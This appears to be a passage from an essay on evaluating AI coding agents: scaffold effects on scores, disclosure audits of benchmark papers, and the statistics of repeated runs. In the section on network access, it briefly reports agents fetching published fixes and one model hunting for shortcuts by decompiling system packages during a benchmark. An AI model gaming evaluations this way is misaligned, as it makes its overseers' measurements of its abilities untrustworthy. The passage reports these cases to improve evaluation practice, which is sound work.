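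Training in more scaffolds did not always raise the score. With the smaller model, the score on the unseen combinations rose from 37.3% with one training scaffold to 48.8% with three and 52.8% with the chosen 18. Eighteen scaffolds picked at random gave 47.9%, and training in all 243 did worse than the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the test scaffolds. Most of the gain came from training in more than one scaffold, and the rest depended on which scaffolds were used.

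#### Using other scaffolds only after failure

*Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses scaffold variety for another purpose, to improve a model in its original scaffold. A group of eight attempts in the base scaffold gives GRPO no training signal if they all fail, so the method picks eight variants of that scaffold and has the same model try once in each. These new attempts replace the failed group in training.

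The table gives avg@3 for Qwen3.5-4B, always tested in the base scaffold. AppWorld involves operating applications through their programming interfaces, SWE-Gym involves repairing software, and DBBench involves working with databases.

| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 17.5% | 56.9% |
| Base scaffold only | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
| Base scaffold, with eight new attempts after a failed group | 51.9% | 23.3% | 64.7% |
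| Fixed mix of base scaffold and Claude Code | 46.7% | 23.3% | 62.8% |
| Variants after a failed group | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |

Extra attempts in the base scaffold explain only a small part of the improvement, so the variants must have helped. Training with a fixed mix that included Claude Code gave lower scores than ordinary training did on two benchmarks and a slightly higher score on the third. These differences are at most 2.3 points, and the main method's results varied by about 1.5 to 1.8 points between runs, so the mix may have made no real difference.

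The model trained with variants also had the highest pass@3 of the compared models in Claude Code and OpenClaw, beating even the model trained partly in Claude Code. It still scored lower in both than in the base scaffold, so the method reduced the dependence on the scaffold without removing it.

#### Mixed data that did not help enough

These results seem to conflict with those of Nex-N1. That model learned from attempts in several formats, but training improved its scores much less in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands and Claude Code. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that mixing scaffolds is not enough.

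The findings are compatible if variety helps mainly in scaffolds that resemble those in the mix. Bai and colleagues tested combinations that share all their parts with the training scaffolds, and the benefit there was about three times as large as in Claude Code. Peng and colleagues trained a model on attempts from two scaffolds, and it scored above 60% in both but 45.0% in a third. The training method could also explain the difference, because Nex-N1 was fine-tuned on recorded attempts, whereas Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and no experiment here varies the training method and the mix of scaffolds separately. Nex-N1 is therefore good evidence that training on a mix of scaffolds can fail, but not that it generally does.

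The KwaiKAT Team trained KAT-Coder-V2.5 on the broadest mix of scaffolds, using reinforcement learning in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, OpenHands and others. They also randomised tool names, argument conventions and output formats, and added faults such as missing software and truncated outputs. The model scores 65.2% on SWE-bench Pro, second to Claude Opus 4.8 among the five models compared. But the main evaluation uses Claude Code, one of the training scaffolds, so it doesn't test whether the variety helped in unfamiliar scaffolds.

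A model can score almost equally well in different scaffolds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's averages in Liu and Han's three scaffolds were within 2 points of each other on the larger set of tasks. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek-AI (2026) attributes the model's post-training advances to larger-scale automatic generation of data, tasks and environments, with no new training algorithm. This does not establish why the scores are so close. The model may have learned habits that work in any scaffold, or most of these tasks may be easy enough for it that the scaffold matters little. The second explanation fits the 14-point gap between two of the scaffolds on the hardest tasks.

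### Testing before or after adaptation

Running an unchanged model in a new scaffold shows how well it works there now, which is what a customer needs to know when choosing a scaffold for a model they cannot train. A developer deciding which scaffold to train in needs to compare the results of training the model further in each one with the same budget. For double clicks, the first test gives a loss of 12 points and the second a gain of 5. Both results are correct, so a report has to state which test it ran and, for the second, how much further training each model received.

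Even the first test's result applies only to the version of the model tested. On AppWorld, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues had a group of language models choose the most suitable variant of the scaffold for each task. These choices beat the base scaffold by 13.5 points in avg@3 before training and by 4.6 points after. A developer who picks a scaffold early and then keeps training the model may therefore lose most of the advantage that justified the choice.

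The training that Peng and colleagues did in mini-SWE-agent brought no measurable benefit in OpenHands, but it may still make further training there more effective. To find out, they would have to train both the base model and the already trained model in OpenHands for the same number of updates and compare their scores.

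## What should a report of an agent's score contain?

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about 10 points apart for what looked like the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code but could not work out which score to cite. The reports used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed version in the meantime.

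That experience led them to audit twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for single answers. They asked whether a reader could work out what was run from the paper and its public code. Each of five fields earned 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none:

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Single-answer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, task subset, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
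| Scaffold, tools, limits, container | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Overall** | **0.38** | **0.66** |

None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified its container exactly. Several named a container by its tag, a label such as "latest" that the owner can later attach to different contents. A *digest*, a code computed from the contents, would have permanently identified the exact version used.

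The gap between the two groups comes from the fields for the benchmark's identity, the cost and the failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute part of it to the scaffold field, which only agent papers have, but leaving that field out would lower the agent papers' mean from 0.38 to 0.36. The cost scores are also inconsistent. MBPP's paper earned full marks for reporting its training computation, while SWE-bench's paper earned zero although it reports training computation too. If MBPP's paper had also earned zero, the single-answer mean would be 0.59.

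One person did all the scoring in a single pass, but changing three of the 40 marks for agent papers by half a point would move their mean by less than 0.04. The choice of papers limits the audit more, because a paper that introduces a benchmark differs from a model announcement, and SWE-bench's paper predates most of the scaffolds people now use on it.

### What a laboratory and two leaderboards publish

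DeepSeek's report on its latest small model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, contains much more than those papers did. It compares eight scaffold configurations on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering benchmark. For these scores DeepSeek lists the attempts per task (three and eight), the temperature, the context length, a limit of 500 steps and the versions of most scaffolds. The scores have no margins of error:

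| Scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The main table, which compares the model with its competitors, contains only 74.2% and 90.6%, the highest scores in the two columns, which come from different scaffolds. DeepSeek may not have selected them for being the highest, since it explains that mini-SWE-agent is the official setup for DeepSWE. But the choice changes the ranking on DeepSWE, where DeepSeek writes that its model surpasses Claude Opus 5 (74.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0%). In each of the other seven configurations, it would be behind both. The setup section names scaffolds only for DeepSeek's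 own model, so readers cannot tell whether the competitors also ran in a scaffold that suited them.

The lead over Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is 1.5 points. If that version has 89 tasks, as version 2.0 did, three attempts at each task make 267 attempts, and 1.5 points is a difference of four successful attempts.

Leaderboards often leave out different information. Terminal-Bench's developers publish a chart for Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of 70 scientific tasks, that lists each model's scaffold but not the number of attempts or the margin of error. Readers can partly infer the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol is in second place with 22.4%. One attempt per task couldn't give that score, because the nearest possible scores are 21.4% and 22.9%. It fits 47 successes in 210 attempts, or three attempts per task. Claude Fable 5, in third place with 21.4%, would then have 45 successes,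 two fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has another problem, because it ranks systems that choose among several attempts alongside agents that make only one.

Readers can rarely fill these gaps from other people's measurements. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a guide from Hugging Face, cites a study in which 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one source. For nearly every published score, then, readers have only the original report.

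### What the published recommendations cover

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend that evaluators estimate pass@1 from several runs, use a power analysis to decide how many, and consider also reporting pass@k and pass^k. All three recommendations address random variation between runs, and none requires evaluators to name the scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks cannot support a comparison of models unless the report discloses the scaffold. They accept either running every model in one fixed scaffold, or running several models in several scaffolds and reporting how much of the variation comes from the models and how much from the scaffolds. A report that uses several scaffolds should also count how often the order of two models reverses between scaffolds. The order can also reverse by chance, so that count means little without repeated runs.

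Liu and Han ask researchers to publish a rerun next to every difference between scaffolds, as the missing control. They also report that a single comparison on 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's reporting template is the most comprehensive, but it has no field for a margin of error. It includes the number of attempts per task but allows just one, so a report of a single lucky run could get full marks. They acknowledge that disclosure does not make a result trustworthy.

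Keeping an evaluation's tasks secret makes it less likely that models have trained on them, but it also makes outside review harder. According to PyTorchKR, Hugging Face's guide *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) recommends protecting the tasks where necessary while still publishing the scaffold, the grading method and the reasoning behind the tasks' design.

These recommendations hardly conflict, and a good report can follow all of them.

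### What to print with the score

The main figure should be the mean over every run made under the stated conditions, with the number of runs beside it. A developer who publishes the best of five runs adds about 1.7 points through luck. Developers should also fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping when the average looks good is another way of selecting for luck. The report should say whether the interval applies only to these tasks or also to similar ones, since one interval can be several times as wide as the other.

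pass@k belongs in the report if the intended users can check each attempt, and pass^k if they will leave the agent unattended. Both need k and n, the number of attempts per task. The simplest way to satisfy every reader is to publish the number of successes for each task. For a benchmark of 500 tasks this is a list of 500 small numbers, and from it anyone can calculate every pass@k and pass^k up to n, compute an interval or compare the agent with another one task by task.

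If the system makes several attempts and submits one, the report has to describe the selection rule, including whether it could use the grading tests. The report should also give the score for a single attempt next to the score with selection, so readers can see how much selection added.

A report should give the scaffold's exact version as well as its name, because popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite. The version may turn out not to matter. In DeepSeek's tests on DeepSWE, four releases of Claude Code scored within 1.4 points of each other. But readers can check this only if they know the versions. For a model behind an API, the report should also give the date of the run, since a provider can give a new model the same name.

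The reported sampling settings should include the reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model writes before it acts. Increasing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 on the developer's scale raised its DeepSWE score from 66.0% to 74.2%. This 8.2-point gain is nearly as large as the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the eight configurations.

A report should state the step, token and time limits, because their effects can be mistaken for differences in ability. PyTorchKR describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which moving OpenAI models from the Codex scaffold to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when the agents had more time per task, so the audit attributed it mainly to the time limit, whereas a reader who saw only the two scores would have attributed it to the scaffold.

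*Network access.* The report should state what the agent could reach, because agents with web access often fetched the published fix in Liu and Han's early runs. Blocking the network may not be enough. DeepSeek also removed the history of code changes and cleared stored packages from the containers, but its model still looked for shortcuts. In a security benchmark, for example, it decompiled Ubuntu system packages to find vulnerabilities.

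A report should give the checker's version and some evidence that the checker tests the right thing. In the Hugging Face guide's example, an agent has to fit curves to the peaks in a graphene spectrum and report a ratio that indicates defects. A script that only read the peak heights, without fitting anything, got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so the checker was revised to test the fitted values too.

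*Lost attempts.* Some attempts fail because a container or server crashes. An evaluator can count them as failures, repeat them or leave them out, and the report should state which rule was used and how many attempts it affected. Liu and Han leave them out but score attempts that reach a limit like any others. In one run, Qwen3.8-27B passed 19 of 43 tasks in Claude Code (44.2%). Counting the two lost tasks as failures would lower the score to 42.2%.

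Readers can sometimes tell from the scores that attempts may be missing. Eleven of the Terminal-Bench scores in DeepSeek's scaffold tables are consistent with 267 attempts, but no number of successes out of 267 rounds to Codex's 84.1%. 222 successes out of 264 would, as if the results for one task were missing. There may be another explanation, which the report could have given in one line.

A report should count failures by type, because the count can change how readers interpret the score. In the spectrum example, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 attempts. It produced no results file in 11 of them and a wrong fit in the other two, so its developers would learn little about curve fitting from the score. The report should also give the input, cached and output tokens alongside the cost in dollars, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

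Filling in all this by hand for every run would be tedious. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions in the twelve papers but no false statements, and they conclude that evaluation software should write the record automatically. They provide changes of about 30 lines each that make two existing programs save the settings to a file at the end of a run. Leaderboard operators could ask for this file with each submission and group entries that share a benchmark version and a scaffold.

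### What a claim about training needs

A developer who claims that training improved a model should run the base model and the trained model in at least two scaffolds, including one that was not used in the training. Results in that scaffold show whether a gain seen in the other persists when the tools and prompts change. The developer should choose it before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to try several and publish only the one with the largest gain.

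In each scaffold, both models should get the same number of runs, the same limits and the same amount of work on prompts and parsers. Either both or neither should get a written plan. If the base model gets less effort, part of the measured gain comes from that difference.

Temperature is harder to equalise, because the two models may have different recommended settings. Running each model at its own setting best matches how people will use it, and one extra run of both at a shared temperature shows how much the choice matters. The report should also state how many attempts contained no valid action. Without that count, readers cannot tell a model that cannot fix bugs from one whose commands the scaffold cannot parse.

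### One invented result, reported twice

Suppose a company announces that its new training method raises a coding model's score from 40.8% to 51.6% on a benchmark of 500 tasks. That 10.8-point gain is far too large to be explained by chance variation between two single runs. A reader would reasonably conclude that the training is very effective and that anyone using the base model should switch to the newly trained one.

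Now suppose that the company publishes a full report. It made five runs of each model in each of two scaffolds:

| | Base model | Trained model | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, training scaffold | 45.0% | 49.8% | +4.8 (2.7 to 6.9) |
| Mean score, second scaffold | 41.2% | 43.0% | +1.8 (−0.3 to 3.9) |
| pass@5, training scaffold | 64.4% | 65.6% | +1.2 |
| pass^5, training scaffold | 25.6% | 32.4% | +6.8 |
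| Cost per attempt, training scaffold | $0.70 | $1.10 | +$0.40 |

The report also includes the agents' limits: no network access, one hour per task and at most 200 steps. Infrastructure faults ended 12 of the 10,000 attempts, and those 12 count as failures. The intervals apply to similar tasks and are based on an assumed standard deviation of 14 points in the true gain between tasks.

It also explains the two numbers in the announcement. The 40.8% came from one run of the base model in an older release of the scaffold, and the 51.6% was the best of the trained model's five runs in the new release. The 10.8 points therefore divide as follows:

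```
new scaffold release, and luck in the single run    45.0 − 40.8  =   4.2
training                                            49.8 − 45.0  =   4.8
best run instead of the mean                        51.6 − 49.8  =   1.8

----

10.8
```

Training improved the model, but by less than half the announced amount. The gain may be zero outside the training scaffold. It may also be the same in both scaffolds, because the 3.0-point difference between the two gains is only about two standard errors.

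The other rows show that the trained model solves hardly any more tasks within five attempts, but solves more of them in all five attempts. A company that wants to run an agent unattended in the scaffold used for training therefore has a good reason to switch.

A programmer with thorough tests may not. From the published successes per task, this programmer can calculate that the base model's pass@2 is 54.8%. A second attempt is necessary only after a failure, which happens 55% of the time, so two tries with the base model cost on average $0.70 × 1.55, or about $1.09 per task. One try with the trained model costs $1.10 and succeeds 49.8% of the time. For the same money, retrying with the base model solves 5 points more. (This assumes that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones and that the programmer's tests are as reliable as the benchmark's.)

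### One common scaffold or each model's best?

If model A scores 50% in one scaffold and model B scores 54% in another, we can't tell from these scores whether B is the better model. Running both in the same scaffold removes this ambiguity and takes less work than looking for the best scaffold for each.

The objection to a standard scaffold is that no scaffold is neutral. OpenCode trailed mini-SWE-agent with one model and led it with another, so making either one the standard would favour some models over others. Zhang and colleagues accept a common scaffold as a valid design but oppose imposing it everywhere, because its design choices interact with the models and a fixed standard leaves no room to improve the scaffold. They add that people read the same score as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress or a description of a particular agent, but only the last reading is well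 defined.

Testing each model in its best scaffold comes closer to measuring what a customer can buy, but the result depends on how thoroughly the tester searched for that scaffold. A company that tries eight scaffolds for its own model and one for a competitor's has an advantage even if the models and scaffolds are all equally good, because the highest of eight scores is usually inflated by chance.

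The best scaffold for a model can also change with the benchmark. In DeepSeek's tests on DeepSWE, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest in mini-SWE-agent and lowest in OpenCode, 8.7 points apart. When Liu and Han ran the same model on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it scored highest in OpenCode and lowest in mini-SWE-agent, 14 points apart. The two tests also used different settings, so the tasks may not be the only reason for the reversal. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model's best scaffold in one evaluation will be its best in another.

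Some rankings mix the two approaches. On Terminal-Bench-Science, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI ran in their own companies' scaffolds, while GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 ran in Claude Code, which neither model's developer makes. They scored 8.1% and 7.1%, and might score higher in a different scaffold.

The choice of scaffold should depend on the claim. A claim that one model is better than another requires testing both in the same scaffold, and preferably in two, because a lead that holds in both scaffolds is much less likely to come from a scaffold that happens to suit one model. A claim about a product requires the scaffold that the product uses. If a developer wants to report the best of several scaffolds, the fair method is to try the same number of scaffolds for every model, choose each model's best one on one part of the benchmark and report its score on the rest, so that the luck that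 helped it win doesn't carry over to the reported score.

A separate ranking of scaffolds is also useful. The *Harness Leaderboard* by joelniklaus ranks coding scaffolds for the model and reasoning effort a visitor chooses, and charts cost against accuracy. This helps customers choose a scaffold without implying that one model is better than another.

### Repeated runs or smaller claims?

Repeated runs are expensive. For their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 attempts on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. At that price, with 500 tasks and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points:

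| Aim | Runs per agent | Cost for two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 6-point improvement | 1 | $1,840 |
| Detect a 2-point improvement | 9 | $16,600 |
| Detect a 1-point improvement | 36 | $66,300 |

Running current models on long tasks can cost several times as much. Requiring nine runs for every paper would shut out many university groups and leave the measurement of agents to the companies that sell them.

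A group that finds a 2-point difference from one run per agent has little evidence of an improvement, even if it could not afford more runs. It can still make a smaller claim. Suppose the two scores are 34.8% and 37.0%. The difference is 2.2 points with a standard error of about 2.1, so the group can report a 95% confidence interval that runs from 1.9 points worse to 6.3 points better for the new agent. This interval excludes a large loss and a very large gain, which is often enough to decide whether more runs are worth paying for.

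Readers can also combine small results from different reports, but only if the reports give the settings. If nine groups each publish one run of the same two agents, with the same settings and the results for every task, a later reader has the nine runs that none of the groups could afford. Using different servers would add some variation, but the estimate should include it if people will use the agents on different servers too.

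The cost argument is much weaker for large developers. DeepSeek made eight attempts per task in each of eight configurations on DeepSWE, or 64 attempts per task for one model. It already had the data for good intervals, and calculating them would have taken almost no extra work.

### A minimum for a small budget

Any group can follow much of the protocol without running any more attempts. It can state the model, the date, the scaffold version, the sampling settings, the limits, the network access, the number of runs and the selection rule, and publish the result for each task along with the token counts.

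A group that can afford only one run per agent does best to use as many different tasks as possible. On 500 tasks, the group should call a gap between two scores near 35% an improvement only if it exceeds about 4 points.

The most useful extra purchase is a partial rerun. Suppose the group picks 100 of its 500 tasks at random, runs the unchanged agent on them again and finds that 20 results change from pass to fail or the reverse. The share of changed results estimates twice the mean of p(1 − p), so:

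```
mean of p(1 − p)                                   ≈  0.20 / 2          =  0.10
standard deviation of a single run of 500 tasks    ≈  √(0.10 / 500)     =  1.4 points
```

With 20 changes, this estimate is accurate to within about 10%, compared with about 25% for an estimate from the total scores of ten complete runs. At the price above, the partial rerun costs $184 and the ten runs cost $9,200. The partial rerun could miss a server problem that affects a whole run, but doing it on another day gives some protection.

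Equipment, as well as money, can be an obstacle because a long benchmark run usually requires a workstation and a computer that stays on for a day. *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes testing six open models on rented containers instead and provides the code.

If a small group claims that training improved a model, the only result it cannot leave out is its own run of the base model in the same scaffold and with the same settings. The test in a second scaffold can be small. With one attempt by each model at 100 tasks, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to measure how much of an ordinary gain carries over, but the test will usually reveal a collapse.
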